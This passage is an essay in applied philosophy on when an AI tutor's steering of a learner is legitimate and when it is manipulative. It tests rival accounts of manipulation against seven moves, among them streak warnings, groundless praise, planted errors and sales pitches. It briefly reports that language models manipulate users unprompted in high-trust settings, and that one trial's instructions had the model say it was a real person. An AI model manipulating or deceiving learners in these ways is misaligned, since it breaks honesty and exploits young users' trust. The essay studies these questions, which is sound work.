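# When an AI tutor's steering of a learner is legitimate rather than manipulative

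## How tutors steer learners, and why this needs a justification

Tutoring is teaching fitted to one learner at a time. The tutor watches what the learner does, works out what is causing difficulty and chooses what to say next. Tutors used to be people, but now they are often chatbots, programs that converse using a large language model. Both kinds of tutor influence learners in ways that go well beyond telling them things, some of which look like manipulation. In *Benign Manipulation in Education*, a doctoral thesis in philosophy, Inon (2022) recalls that in his first weeks as a schoolteacher he told pupils he was sure they could do things when he was not, exaggerated the importance of exams he thought minor, and felt "more like a sleek salesman than an educator".

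### What a tutor does besides inform

In 1976 the psychologists David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross described a tutor helping children to build a wooden pyramid puzzle. They called this help scaffolding because it let children finish a task they could not complete alone. Pea (2004) stresses in *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts* that the support is temporary. We would find it strange if a parent kept helping a child who could already manage without it.

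A summary that draws on the psychologist Barbara Rogoff, *Scaffolding Principles (by Bruner and his colleagues)*, lists six parts of the tutor's job:

- getting the child interested in the task, as the tutor defines it
- cutting down the number of steps
- keeping the child after the goal
- marking where the child's work differs from the ideal solution
- controlling frustration and risk
- demonstrating an idealized version of the act

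Only marking the differences and demonstrating the act plainly give the learner information. The rest of the tutor's job is to influence the learner's attention, motivation and feelings, or to change how the task is structured.

This seems to be part of why tutoring works. In *Tutoring*, Merrill, Reiser and colleagues (1994) taped tutors helping students learn the programming language LISP and analyzed every utterance. They concluded that tutors succeed by taking a very active role in leading the problem solving. They inferred this from transcripts, but it fits the 1976 account.

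### Today's AI tutors

A company can turn a chatbot into a tutor by instructing it or by training it. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) describes giving ChatGPT standing instructions, written with teachers, to offer hints and guiding questions instead of outright answers. OpenAI said it planned to train this behavior into its main models later. Google had already taken the training approach. According to its *Guided Learning in Gemini*, better prompting was not enough, so Google built LearnLM, a model that incorporates learning science, and then added LearnLM's abilities to its Gemini models. Researchers also use reinforcement learning, which scores a model's behavior and adjusts the model toward higher scores. *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* (2026) reports that withholding answers is one of the qualities rewarded. Some tutors now plan the course as well. Google's *Supporting students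 with connected AI tools for more personalized learning* announces study notebooks in which Gemini sets a diagnostic quiz, draws up lessons and revises them as results come in.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by the LearnLM Team at Google and the tutoring company Eedi, reports on a mathematics trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK schools and includes the AI tutor's full instructions. The model was to ask one question at a time, address the pupil's particular misconception, try simple questions on a pupil who was unsure or off topic, and let pupils go when they wanted to end. It was not to give the answer or let pupils know that it was a bot, and the sample replies for rude pupils include a reminder that they are speaking to a real person. This was half true in the trial, because a human tutor checked every message before it went out, but it would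 be a lie if the model were used without one.

Most young people who use AI for schoolwork have no such person involved. *Teens in the AI Era* (Common Sense Media, 2026) surveyed 1,017 Americans aged 13 to 17 in spring 2026. Seventy percent used AI for schoolwork. Of those, 68% used general chatbots such as ChatGPT, and only 14% used purpose-built tutors such as Khanmigo. One in ten of all the teenagers said they tried an AI tool first when stuck. *Kids Are Turning to AI Before Adults for Homework Help* (Prothero, 2026) reports that in another Common Sense survey, nearly a quarter of 9- to 17-year-olds would ask a chatbot about schoolwork before a trusted adult. The two figures can both be right, because the first survey also let teenagers answer that they ask a friend or work it out alone.

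One worry about AI tutors calls for more steering, and the other is about the steering itself. The first is that chatbots help too much. In *Do AI tutors empower or enslave learners?*, Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2025) argue that most chatbots students use hand over ready-made information in a fluent, authoritative tone, so that students stop questioning it and feel less in control of their own learning. They favor a tutor that makes the student do the thinking, which means a tutor that steers more. The second worry is that this steering could be manipulative. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding state that leading language models manipulate users unprompted in high-trust settings. Homework help in the evening, with no teacher in the room, is surely such a setting.

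### Some terms

From here on, *steering* means any deliberate influence by a tutor on what a learner does, believes, feels or chooses. The term is neutral and covers both explaining a theorem and flattering the learner.

The range runs from *rational persuasion*, which is giving people reasons and leaving them to judge, to *coercion*, which is getting someone to act by force or by a threat they cannot reasonably resist. Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) introduces it with the example of Irving, who has failed to persuade Tonya with reasons and will not use force. He can still charm her, exaggerate, nag, make her feel guilty, or make her doubt her own judgment so that she relies on his. As a working definition, *manipulation* is influence that is neither coercion nor the offering of honest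 reasons and that goes wrong in some way, though philosophers disagree about how.

*Deception* is deliberately leading someone to believe something one thinks is false. A person can deceive with a true statement. Inon imagines a teacher who expects a pupil to fail but, when the pupil asks about his chances, mentions the one essay he did well on. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use the term *nudge* for a change in how a choice is presented that shifts behavior without removing options or making any of them much harder or more expensive to choose. A surgeon who says that 90% of patients survive an operation, rather than that 10% die, is nudging.

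*Withholding* means that the tutor does not give an answer or explanation it could give, but does not deny having it. Pisan (2026), in *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer*, points out that this is an odd task for a chatbot. Developers normally train models to refuse what they should never produce, but here the answer is harmless, the student can see that the tutor has it, and the tutor must hold it back while staying warm and useful. *Scaffolding* keeps its original sense of temporary help with a step the learner cannot yet do alone, which the tutor removes as the learner improves.

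### Lena's equation

Lena is 15 and stuck on x² − 5x + 6 = 0. She asks her AI tutor for the answer. The left side factors into (x − 2)(x − 3), so x is 2 or 3, and the tutor could just tell her. Or it might do one of these things:

1. Refuse the answer and give a hint, for instance by asking which two numbers multiply to 6 and add up to 5.
2. Switch her to an easier problem without saying why.
3. Say that most of her classmates have finished.
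4. Warn her that she will lose her 40-day streak, the app's count of days in a row on which she has practiced.
5. Say "I'm sure you can do this" with no evidence that she can.
6. Pretend not to know the answer, or plant an error for her to find, such as the factors (x − 1)(x − 6).
7. Keep her chatting after the work is done and mention the paid version.

Much of this is ordinary practice. Pisan's tutor, which serves university programming courses, ranks help in eight levels: encouragement, restating the problem, pointing to the relevant concept, a leading question about the next step, the approach in words, a worked example on a different problem, a partial solution with the key lines blank, and the full solution. Lena's hint belongs to the fourth level. Inon admits to saying "I'm sure you can do this" without grounds.

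Inon retells a famous early example of a tutor pretending not to know, from Rousseau's *Emile*. When Emile doubts that astronomy is any use, his tutor takes him for a walk the next day and pretends to be lost, though they are at the edge of town. Emile, hungry and in tears, works out the way home from the direction of the noon shadow.

The bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby's list of possibly manipulative acts, which Inon also quotes, includes lying and false promises, but also offering incentives, withholding information, flattery and guilt. By that list, Lena's hint and the sales pitch are both possibly manipulative.

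### Four questions to ask of any move

A tutor's move may act on Lena's effort, a belief, a feeling or a choice. The hint acts on her effort, since she still has to find the two numbers. The remark about classmates gives her a belief, which probably makes her feel behind. The streak warning acts on a feeling, the dislike of losing something. Mentioning the paid version is meant to influence a choice about money, unrelated to quadratics.

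*Can Lena see the steering?* She knows when the tutor has refused her. She can see that the problem on the screen has changed, but not why. She can't tell that the tutor has no basis for saying "I'm sure." The planted error works only while she thinks it is a real mistake, but once she has found it, the tutor can admit that it was deliberate.

Lena may want to get tonight's homework over with, and she may also want to pass algebra. Her parents and teacher want her to pass, and the company wants a subscriber. A streak can serve all these purposes at once, which makes it hard to judge. Inon uses the term *benign manipulation* for deliberate influence that is neither coercion nor persuasion by ideal reasoning, where the influencer has good reasons, and not just a sincere belief, to think it will benefit the person.

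Existing systems differ in how much they let a learner stop the steering. According to Axios' *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers* (2025), study mode reminds a student who asks outright for the answer that working it out is the better way to learn, but she can switch the mode off mid-conversation. Eedi's pupils could cancel a tutoring session at any time and get a written hint instead. In Pisan's system, ordinary code sets the highest rung allowed using the student's record and never her messages, so she cannot raise it by anything she types. Only an instructor can open the top rung.

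A learner can also leave the tutor. Of the teenagers in the Common Sense Media survey who used AI for schoolwork, 44% had run into a school block on an AI tool, and 59% of those had turned to a personal device instead. Pisan counts too much refusal as a failure because students who give up on the tutor go back to a chatbot that tells them everything. Still, a learner who can avoid the steering only by leaving has less control than one who can switch it off.

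*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), which covers AI in general, finds that the possible notions of manipulation depend on incentives, intent, harm and covertness. These factors overlap with the four questions, but the questions leave out harm because nobody can judge it from the tutor's move alone. Whether a hint helps or hurts Lena depends on what she learns from it.

### The argument that all teaching is manipulation

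When Inon told people what his thesis was about, they often asked whether all education isn't a form of manipulation. Spelled out, the thought is an argument:

1. Teaching uses influence that is not the offering of reasons.
2. Such influence, where it is not coercion, is manipulation.
3. Manipulation is wrong.
4. So teaching is wrong.

The conclusion applies to teaching only so far as teaching relies on this kind of influence, but the six-part job description suggests that much of it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general version of the argument. If manipulation is all influence other than rational persuasion and coercion, and manipulation is always wrong, then only rational persuasion is ever legitimate. The entry calls this "a radical conclusion that few would be willing to accept". Anyone who rejects it has to give up the definition or the claim that manipulation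 is always wrong.

The first premise seems true. Lena's tutor could try to replace the hint with reasons, but fully explaining why 2 and 3 are the numbers to look for would give her the answer and leave her nothing to do. Reasons alone are also not enough to keep a tired 15-year-old working.

A tutor can't avoid steering a learner, because it has to pick some next problem and speak in some tone, but the particular way it steers still needs a justification. Defenders of nudges have argued that unavoidable influence hardly needs defending, and have said much the same about how surgeons present survival rates. The Encyclopedia gives a counterexample in which a man on a packed subway train, where some jostling is inevitable, uses the crush to bump a job rival out of the door just as it closes. He isn't excused because some bumping was bound to happen. Similarly, Lena's tutor must choose a next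 problem, but it doesn't have to bring up her streak.

The disputed premises are the second and third. The second is about what manipulation is, the third is about when it is wrong, and an answer to one limits the answers to the other. If we use the word broadly enough to cover Lena's hint, it is hard to maintain that manipulation is always wrong. Inon uses the word broadly and holds that manipulation often needs no justification. Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, also rejects the third premise. He argues that manipulation is not wrong even *pro tanto* (wrong in a way that other considerations may outweigh), because no feature that makes acts wrong, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case.

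Their view conflicts with everyday usage, since saying that a tutor manipulated Lena normally means accusing it of doing something wrong. Those who want to keep that meaning must reject the second premise instead, and then explain how a question about two numbers differs from a warning about a streak.

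## What counts as manipulation: the rival accounts applied to tutoring

A good definition of manipulation should explain why a hint and a streak warning seem so different. Philosophers test a definition by looking for clear cases of manipulation that it excludes and innocent influences that it includes, and ordinary teaching supplies many of those innocent influences. Robert Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, revised in March 2026, surveys the main proposals. Deciding that Lena's tutor is manipulating her doesn't settle whether it has good reason to.

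The verdicts depend on facts about Lena's evening, so we assume that the tutor chooses each move on purpose, as a human tutor would. We also assume it is true that most of Lena's classmates have finished and that her streak will end if she stops. Finally, we assume that the easier problem suits whatever she is stuck on, and that the tutor keeps her chatting because the company wants subscribers.

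### Influence that the target does not notice

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) give an influential account in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*. They summarize manipulation as hidden influence, but their full definition is narrower. A manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was influencing her.

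Those who think manipulation must be hidden point out that people feel played when they discover that someone has manipulated them, whereas people who hear an argument or a threat usually know what the other person is trying to do. Requiring secrecy also solves a theoretical problem, which Klenk (2021) describes in *(Online) manipulation* before criticizing the account. If an influence is completely open and the target goes along willingly, it is hard to say what went wrong. If she goes along unwillingly, it looks like coercion. Manipulation could then disappear as a separate category.

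Still, some manipulation is done openly. Klenk borrows a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill in which Janice has booked a trip to New York and her father, Mike, thinks the city is too dangerous. All weekend he tells her that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes, and Janice feels so guilty that she cancels. In a harsher case from Moti Gorin, a man competing for a promotion tempts his rival, a recovering alcoholic, with drink until she relapses, and he doesn't hide his motive.

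Susser and colleagues reply that open guilt-tripping is usually a failed attempt to do it covertly. Once a person knows about an influence, she can weigh it like any other factor in her decision. They would call a habitual open guilt-tripper manipulative, but they say he manipulates someone only when she is unaware of the influence. That doesn't seem right about Mike, who hides nothing and gets what he wants, though it may be right about a clumsy salesman.

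Other defenders say that the manipulator's intention has to be hidden. The Encyclopedia gives the counterexample of a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone and whose intention is obvious.

Klenk also objects that the account makes manipulation depend on how alert the victim is. Suppose a car dealer asks a buyer to imagine what his colleagues will think when they see him in that car. On this account, the dealer hasn't manipulated the buyer if the buyer sees through the tactic, even though the dealer did the same thing. Klenk worries that policymakers might then choose to educate the public, because that is often easier than regulating the people doing the influencing. By the account's standard, a tutoring company could reduce the manipulation in its product by teaching pupils to spot it, without changing the product.

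The short formula also counts a great deal of good teaching as manipulation. Susser and colleagues think that a cafeteria that puts healthier food at eye level is plausibly manipulating its customers, though perhaps with justification. A tutor's order of examples works in much the same way, since few learners notice it and fewer could explain it. The full definition counts less teaching as manipulation. Susser and colleagues ask whether a nudge exploits a weakness or tries to correct it, and the earlier *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum 2018) describes manipulation as the covert *subversion* of someone's decision-making power. A well-chosen sequence of problems doesn't subvert a learner's decision-making power. But the verdict then depends less on whether the influence is hidden than on whether it exploits or subverts, and we need to know what counts as doing either.

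### Influence that bypasses reason or makes it worse

An older idea is that manipulation bypasses a person's reason. Joseph Raz wrote, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that it "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". The idea is appealing because manipulation is supposed to be the opposite of rational persuasion.

The claim that manipulation bypasses reason is too narrow if read literally and too broad if read loosely. Subliminal advertising would bypass reason completely if it worked the way people imagine, but none of the tactics that Irving might try on Tonya does, so a literal reading excludes all the everyday cases. A loose reading, on which any non-rational influence counts, would include graphic warnings that tell smokers nothing new, and dressing up for an interview. Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, gives the example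 of a man who wears cologne on a date, hoping to attract his date without her reflecting on the cologne. Most people wouldn't say he is manipulating her.

Todd suggests two explanations. The man isn't using any special knowledge of her psychology, and people who go on dates know that this sort of thing happens. These explanations support opposite conclusions about tutoring. A tutor that has recorded months of Lena's mistakes knows a lot about her in particular, but everyone knows that tutors hold back answers.

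More recent versions drop the bypassing and say that manipulation makes a person's reasoning go worse. The Encyclopedia quotes three:

- Jason Hanna (2015) suggests that it is the intentional use of non-rational means that "affect the target's deliberation for the worse".
- Gorin (2018) calls it "a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons".
- Massimo Renzo (2025) holds that the manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason.

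For Renzo the victim keeps her ability to reason, and the manipulator makes use of it.

Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes a case that is a problem for Hanna's version. A politician who cares nothing for the environment notices that voters do, gives them good arguments for protecting it, and wins. The voters have reasoned well. Klenk thinks she manipulated them, although some would only call her insincere. Gorin can agree with Klenk, because the politician would have said whatever worked.

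The Encyclopedia itself objects that "reasons" could mean the reasons a person actually has or the ones she thinks she has, and moral reasons or self-interested ones. Until we know which of these manipulation interferes with, it is hard to apply these accounts to anybody. This is a serious gap for a learner, who by definition doesn't yet understand some of the reasons.

### Trickery

Noggle (1996) defines manipulation as the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for such states. A belief falls short if it is false, attention if it dwells on something that matters less to the choice at hand, and an emotion if it doesn't fit the situation. On this account, lying is one kind of manipulation. The account also explains why Iago, who gives Othello false beliefs and unfounded jealousy, is a popular example of a manipulator. Claudia Mills (1995) describes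 the same thing in terms of reasons, saying that the manipulator knowingly offers "bad reasons, disguised as good". Barnhill (2014) adds that falling short is typically, or in the circumstances probably, against the victim's own interest.

Noggle, Mills and Hanna disagree about whose ideals determine whether an influence is manipulative. Noggle and Mills use the influencer's ideals. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (2024) rates Noggle's proposal as the most significant attempt to clarify the concept, but the proposal has an awkward result in the case of Mike, who sincerely thinks that Janice *ought* to feel extremely guilty for worrying her parents. By his own standards he is correcting her emotions, so the proposal implies that he isn't manipulating her. Hanna prefers objective standards, which count Mike as a manipulator but could also count a teacher who sincerely passes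 on a mistake as one.

The trickery account also leaves out cases of plain pressure. In one of Klenk's examples, Mark, a horrible cook, tells his wife Carola to eat the lunch he made or he will hurt himself. She needn't believe anything false or feel anything inappropriate. And some tricks don't seem to be manipulation. Todd adapts a case from Joel Rudinow about a man at a fork in the road who sends drivers bound for Pinsk to Minsk, because he gets a dollar for every car that reaches Minsk. The drivers are tricked, but "manipulated" seems too strong a word. Todd thinks the trick isn't sophisticated enough, because it relies only on the general fact that people trust directions.

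Teaching adds a different sort of counterexample. Inon's list of dubious classroom techniques includes telling pupils that the angles of a triangle always add up to 180°, which is true only on a flat surface. Lena's tutor will probably tell her that x² = −1 has no solution, and a few years later she will learn about the complex numbers, where it has two. Strictly, the tutor means her to believe something it knows to be false. If that is manipulation, so is much of school mathematics. Barnhill's extra clause avoids this result, since the simplification serves Lena's interests, but it makes the definition depend partly on whether the influence is good for her.

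### Pressure, and an attempt to unite it with trickery

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King's 1986 work on medical consent gives an example, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, of a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that he should take it. He could refuse without overwhelming difficulty, but it would be awkward and he wants to stay on good terms with the doctor, so he agrees. Faden, Beauchamp and King place such cases on a scale of pressure from rational persuasion, which involves none, to coercion, which involves the most, with manipulation in between. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver (1992) put the upper limit of manipulation at incentives so strong that it would be unreasonable to expect any rational person to resist.

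This account easily covers nagging and peer pressure, but not pure misdirection, which puts no pressure on anyone. Most of these authors therefore claim only that pressure is one way to manipulate. Even that seems too broad for schools, where deadlines and marks put pressure on students. Rudinow's 1978 definition is narrower. It counts pressure as manipulative only when the manipulator aims it at a weakness that they think will leave the target unable to resist.

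One could combine the accounts and count influence as manipulation if it meets any one of them. Rudinow did so, and Inon does it with more accounts. To assess what teachers do, Inon classifies as manipulation any attempt to influence others that involves deception, trickery, subversion of rationality, pressure or a failure to track reasons. This checklist is useful, but it doesn't explain what the items have in common.

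Noggle (2020), in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation*, proposes that trickery and pressure both involve a mistake. Trickery causes a mistake in what someone believes, feels or attends to. Pressure works only if the target acts *akratically* (against her own better judgment), which is also a mistake. A boy who smokes because his friends keep pressuring him, even though he thinks he shouldn't, makes this kind of mistake. Noggle's book *Manipulation* (2025) develops the idea into what he calls the Mistake Account, according to which manipulation is influence that operates by inducing a mistake.

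It is an elegant solution, but I doubt that all pressure fits.

Carola is a hard case. If she takes Mark's threat seriously, eating a bad lunch may be sensible, and she acts on her better judgment when she eats it. In his Encyclopedia entry, Noggle leaves open whether readers will find the claim about akrasia convincing and points to criticism by Shlomo Cohen.

### Careless influence

Klenk looks for the common factor in the manipulator. On his account, someone manipulates you if and only if

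- he aims to get you to do, think or feel something by some method, and
- he disregards whether that method reveals to you whatever reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

A manipulator can be quite sure that there are good reasons to do what he urges. A car dealer may honestly believe that the car suits the buyer and still play on the buyer's pride because that sells cars. He is a manipulator because he would have used the same method even if it revealed no reasons to the buyer. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (Klenk, 2022) compares this to bullshit in Harry Frankfurt's sense. Unlike a liar, who wants you to believe something false, a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true.

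The account covers Mike, Mark and the open tempter without requiring secrecy, false beliefs or weakness of will. It also allows legitimate influence by means other than argument. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk explains that a method reveals reasons if it makes a person more likely to recognize her reasons and act on them, and that a picture or a display of emotion can do this.

The man with the cologne is a problem for Klenk's account, though. He surely hasn't asked himself whether the scent reveals any reasons for liking him, so he seems to count as a manipulator. Klenk accepts such results. He uses the word "manipulate" without implying disapproval, so he thinks that lovers manipulate each other and that parents manipulate small children, often permissibly. Readers who want the word to carry disapproval will find his account too broad.

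Klenk's account also implies, surprisingly, that two tutors can give Lena the same hint in the same words and only one of them manipulates her. The first tutor gives the hint because it will help her see how the factors work, and would switch to another if it didn't. The second, which does manipulate her, gives it because hints keep pupils subscribed, and would hand over the answer instead if that kept more of them subscribed. None of the other definitions gives so much weight to the tutor's reason for choosing a hint that is otherwise good teaching.

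### A cluster without a border

Perhaps there is no common factor. Todd suggests that cases of manipulation may have only a family resemblance, and Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that none of the features people associate with the word is either necessary or sufficient. Cohen's 2025 book, *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation*, is the fullest defense of this view. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes it, to see an influence as manipulation is to find it apt to describe the influencer as operating a person like a mechanism. How apt that is depends on several features:

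- the influencer intends to work on the person in this way
- the influence operates by "getting into the target's head"
- it exploits psychological vulnerabilities
- it isn't transparent
- it has effects the person doesn't want
- it departs from what we would expect in the situation.

An influence can have more or fewer of these features, and most of them come in degrees. Some influences are clearly manipulative and others clearly are not, but no line separates the two.

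Noggle's and Cohen's books appeared within months of each other. In *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert*, De Marco and Davies announced an exchange between Noggle and Cohen for September 2026, with comments by four other philosophers to follow in March 2027.

A cluster account makes few firm predictions, which makes it hard to refute with a counterexample but also unsatisfying. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, defend this kind of vagueness by adapting the remark that geologists study mountains even though nobody can say exactly where a hill becomes a mountain. But they note that if manipulative acts share no feature, no single moral reason can count against all of them. Most of the disputed moves in tutoring are borderline cases, where a cluster account helps a designer least.

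### The seven moves compared

None of these philosophers wrote about Lena, so the verdicts in the table are inferences from their definitions. "Worse reasoning" covers Hanna's, Gorin's and Renzo's versions of that account.

| Move | Hidden influence | Worse reasoning | Trickery | Pressure | Mistake | Careless influence | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hint, no answer | No | No | No | Slight | No | No | Far from clear cases |
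| 2. Silent switch to an easier problem | Hidden, but exploits no weakness | No | No | No | No | Depends on the aim | Fairly far |
| 3. "Most of your classmates have finished" | If she misses the purpose | If it distracts her | If the tutor thinks it beside the point | Yes | If it misleads her or overrides her judgment | Yes, if chosen for its sting | Middle |
| 4. Streak warning | No | If it replaces better reasons | If it stirs up undue alarm | Yes | If she practices against her better judgment | Yes | Middle |
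| 5. Unfounded "I'm sure you can do this" | Yes | Usually | Yes | Slight | Yes | Yes | Middle |
| 6. Feigned ignorance or planted error | Yes | No, if it leads her to the reasons | Yes, except for Barnhill | No | Yes, for a while | No | Middle |
| 7. Extra chat and sales pitch | Chat yes, pitch no | Yes | If she takes the chat for help | If leaving feels rude | If she stays or pays by mistake | Yes | Near clear cases |

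**The hint.** Only the pressure account gives any reason to call the hint manipulative. By refusing to give the answer, the tutor makes it harder for Lena to avoid thinking, and harder still if she has no way to get the solution at all. Rudinow's narrower version of the account gives no such reason, because the tutor isn't exploiting a weakness.

**The silent switch** is the clearest case of hidden influence that causes no mistake. Lena doesn't know why the problem changed, but she believes nothing false as a result, and an easier problem with the same structure should help her reason about the harder one. If the switch were meant to make her think she had mastered the original problem, it would be a trick.

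On Klenk's account, whether giving the learner an easier problem is manipulative depends on the tutor's aim. If the aim is for her to see how factoring works, the easier problem reveals the reasons she needs. If the aim is only to stop her from quitting, and any distraction would have worked, the tutor is being careless.

Inon describes parents who used to take the long way home from the grandparents' house so that their son would fall asleep in the car. At two and a half, he asked why it was so quick to get there and took so long to get back. Inon finds nothing objectionable in what the parents did, but calls it manipulation of the child's environment and points out that the boy had noticed something he couldn't explain. Mills wouldn't call it manipulation, because she reserves the word for interfering with what goes on inside a person, not changing the person's situation. Lena's tutor also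 changes her situation, and she might well notice something she can't explain, as the boy did.

Susser and colleagues list telling people what others have decided as a way to exploit the pull of conformity. The tutor's remark about Lena's classmates is true, but a true remark can still trick someone by drawing her attention to the wrong thing. How quickly other people finished has no bearing on whether x is 2 or 3. If Lena has decided that the problem is impossible, though, the news that most of the class has solved it is evidence that it isn't. The remark would then reveal a reason, and a tutor that chose it for that purpose wouldn't be careless.

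The streak warning is open, so it isn't manipulation under the hidden-influence account, unless the company's interest in daily use counts as a hidden intention. It is pressure under any interpretation, because it tells learners they will lose their streak if they stop.

On Noggle's Mistake Account, the same streak warning can be manipulative at night but not in the afternoon. Suppose it is 11 at night and Lena thinks she should go to bed. If the warning gets her to practice for ten more minutes to save her streak, she acts against her better judgment and has been manipulated. Now suppose it is 5 in the afternoon and she is watching videos, though she thinks she ought to practice. This time the warning helps her overcome akrasia. Renzo could still object to the afternoon warning if it gets her to do the right thing for the wrong reason, practicing to protect her streak rather than to learn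 algebra.

When the tutor tells Lena "I'm sure you can do this," she may come away believing that she can solve the equation and that the tutor has grounds for thinking so. The first belief may be true, but the tutor knows the second is false, which is enough for trickery. Klenk's comparison with bullshit also fits, because a tutor that says this to everyone is indifferent to whether it is true of Lena. Hanna could be more lenient, because if Lena was underrating herself, groundless praise might bring her estimate closer to the truth and improve her reasoning. Reassuring Lena also resembles a case that Cohen counts as manipulation but regards as innocuous, in which someone calms another person's insecurities by non-rational means so that a social encounter goes better.

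**The planted error.** A planted error is manipulation on the trickery account but not on the carelessness account. The tutor offers (x − 1)(x − 6) and intends Lena to take it seriously. It multiplies out to x² − 7x + 6, which has the right last term but the wrong middle one. For a minute or so she may believe something false because the tutor intended her to, which makes it a trick on Noggle's 1996 account and an induced mistake on his later one. But the tutor isn't being careless, because it chose this error to help her see what conditions the two numbers must meet. Feigned ignorance that gets Lena to explain her working is a similar case.

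Klenk's account seems more accurate about what happens to Lena's understanding of algebra, and Noggle's about what happens to her trust in the tutor. Barnhill's account probably wouldn't count the tutor's steering as manipulation, because it requires that the lapse be against the person's interest.

**The chat and the sales pitch.** Every account gives some grounds for objecting to a friendly chat that leads into a sales pitch, or would if the details were slightly different. A plainly labeled offer of the paid version, made once, would be ordinary advertising. This offer comes close to the clear cases of manipulation because Lena may take the conversation leading up to it for help or company.

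### Reasons that a learner cannot yet see

Tutoring poses the most difficulty for accounts that define manipulation in terms of reasons. The reason Lena feels most strongly right now is that she wants to finish her homework. If manipulation means interfering with the reasons she currently recognizes, a tutor that refuses to give her the answer is close to manipulating her. If it means interfering with the reasons she really has, including reasons to learn algebra that she doesn't appreciate, a tutor that knows what is good for her could frighten her into practicing and claim that it was only helping her respond to her reasons. Renzo's clause about acting for the wrong reason rules this out, but it also makes ordinary rewards such as gold stars suspect.

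In an example from Klenk with the same structure, Kelly wants Bart to vote for the better candidate. Bart's other beliefs and the people he trusts leave him able to take in only evidence that supports the other candidate. So Kelly appeals to his enthusiasm for donkeys, the emblem of the better candidate's party, and gets him to the right conclusion. Klenk uses the case to question whether trickery is enough for manipulation, and says he is unsure whether Kelly manipulated Bart.

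A tutor is often in Kelly's position, except that it can change what the learner is able to take in. Reasons to believe that x is 2 or 3 are different from reasons to spend the evening finding out. The hint and the planted error both withhold the first kind for a few minutes so that Lena can discover them herself. If all goes well, by the end she will understand why the answer is right, and she could look back and see what the tutor was doing. By contrast, Kelly's appeal to donkeys never brings Bart any closer to the evidence.

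This suggests that reason-based accounts should judge a tutor's move over the whole exercise, not while the learner doesn't yet see the reasons for it. They then needn't condemn withholding, but they become harder to apply, because a tutor can always promise that the reasons will become clear later, and reasons of the second sort may take years. Lena might not see the point of quadratics until she studies physics, if she ever does. Klenk observes that parents often choose whatever gets a thing done because their children don't yet grasp reasons well enough, and on his account this is manipulation even when the parents are right about the reasons. The streak warning is similar, because Lena learns nothing about why algebra is worth her time from keeping a streak going, however long it lasts.

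### Where the accounts agree

Despite the differences shown in the table, all the accounts distinguish manipulation from honestly giving someone reasons. On nearly all of them, whether an influence is manipulative depends on how it works on a person rather than on its results. Barnhill's clause about self-interest is the main exception. So a tutor can't show that it isn't manipulating Lena merely by pointing to her test results.

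Under each account, the tutor's words alone are also not enough to tell whether it manipulated Lena. The same remark about her classmates can be evidence or a goad, depending on what she believed beforehand, what the tutor was trying to achieve, and sometimes what it would have done instead.

On almost every account, the plain hint is not manipulation. The argument that all teaching is manipulation depends on the premise that any influence other than giving reasons or coercing counts as manipulation. Only the broadest versions of the bypassing and pressure accounts support that premise. Lena's tutor can influence her effort without giving her a full set of reasons and still not manipulate her, as long as it doesn't mislead her, exploit her weaknesses or ignore whether she comes to understand.

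## Whether manipulating a learner for their own good is wrong

Suppose Lena plans to drop mathematics next year. Her teacher, Mr. Hall, thinks an advanced class would open up careers she hasn't considered and make her better at questioning her assumptions. She has already heard the argument about careers and dismissed it. So he tells her that he needs an answer by Friday and that the class has one place left, when in fact it has a dozen. She signs up, and two years later she is glad to have more options than she would have had otherwise.

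The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a less detailed version of this case, in which a teacher manipulates a student into taking a class that ends up enhancing her autonomy. The entry doesn't specify the method, but inventing a shortage counts as manipulation on nearly every account.

### Three claims about wrongness

People who say that manipulation is wrong may mean any of three things:

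- It is *absolutely* wrong, whatever is at stake.
- It is wrong *pro tanto*, so it always counts against an act but may not settle the matter.
- It is *presumptively* wrong. We should assume it is wrong until something defeats the presumption, and then it doesn't count against the act at all.

Few philosophers accept the absolute claim. The Encyclopedia's counterexample is an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb.

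The other two claims are easy to confuse. If you break a promise to meet a friend for lunch because you are driving someone to the hospital, the promise still counted for something, and you owe the friend an apology. If the friend had released you from the promise, you would owe no apology. Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, calls the first case an exception and the second an exemption. For Mr. Hall, the difference is whether he had any reason to look for an honest method. Suppose a former student could have persuaded Lena just as well by talking to her over coffee. If manipulation always counts against an act, Mr. Hall should have arranged that conversation, but if something had defeated the presumption against manipulation, he could have picked either method.

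Marcia Baron (2014) combines the two claims. In her view, we should presume that manipulation is wrong, but the presumption can be defeated in some cases, such as misdirection in a game or playing on an audience's emotions in a theater. In all other cases, manipulation is wrong pro tanto, so a great enough good can still outweigh the wrong. Cohen and Inon reject even the presumption.

Mr. Hall wasn't playing a game. Whether Lena's good excuses him depends on what was wrong with tricking her in the first place.

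### Harm

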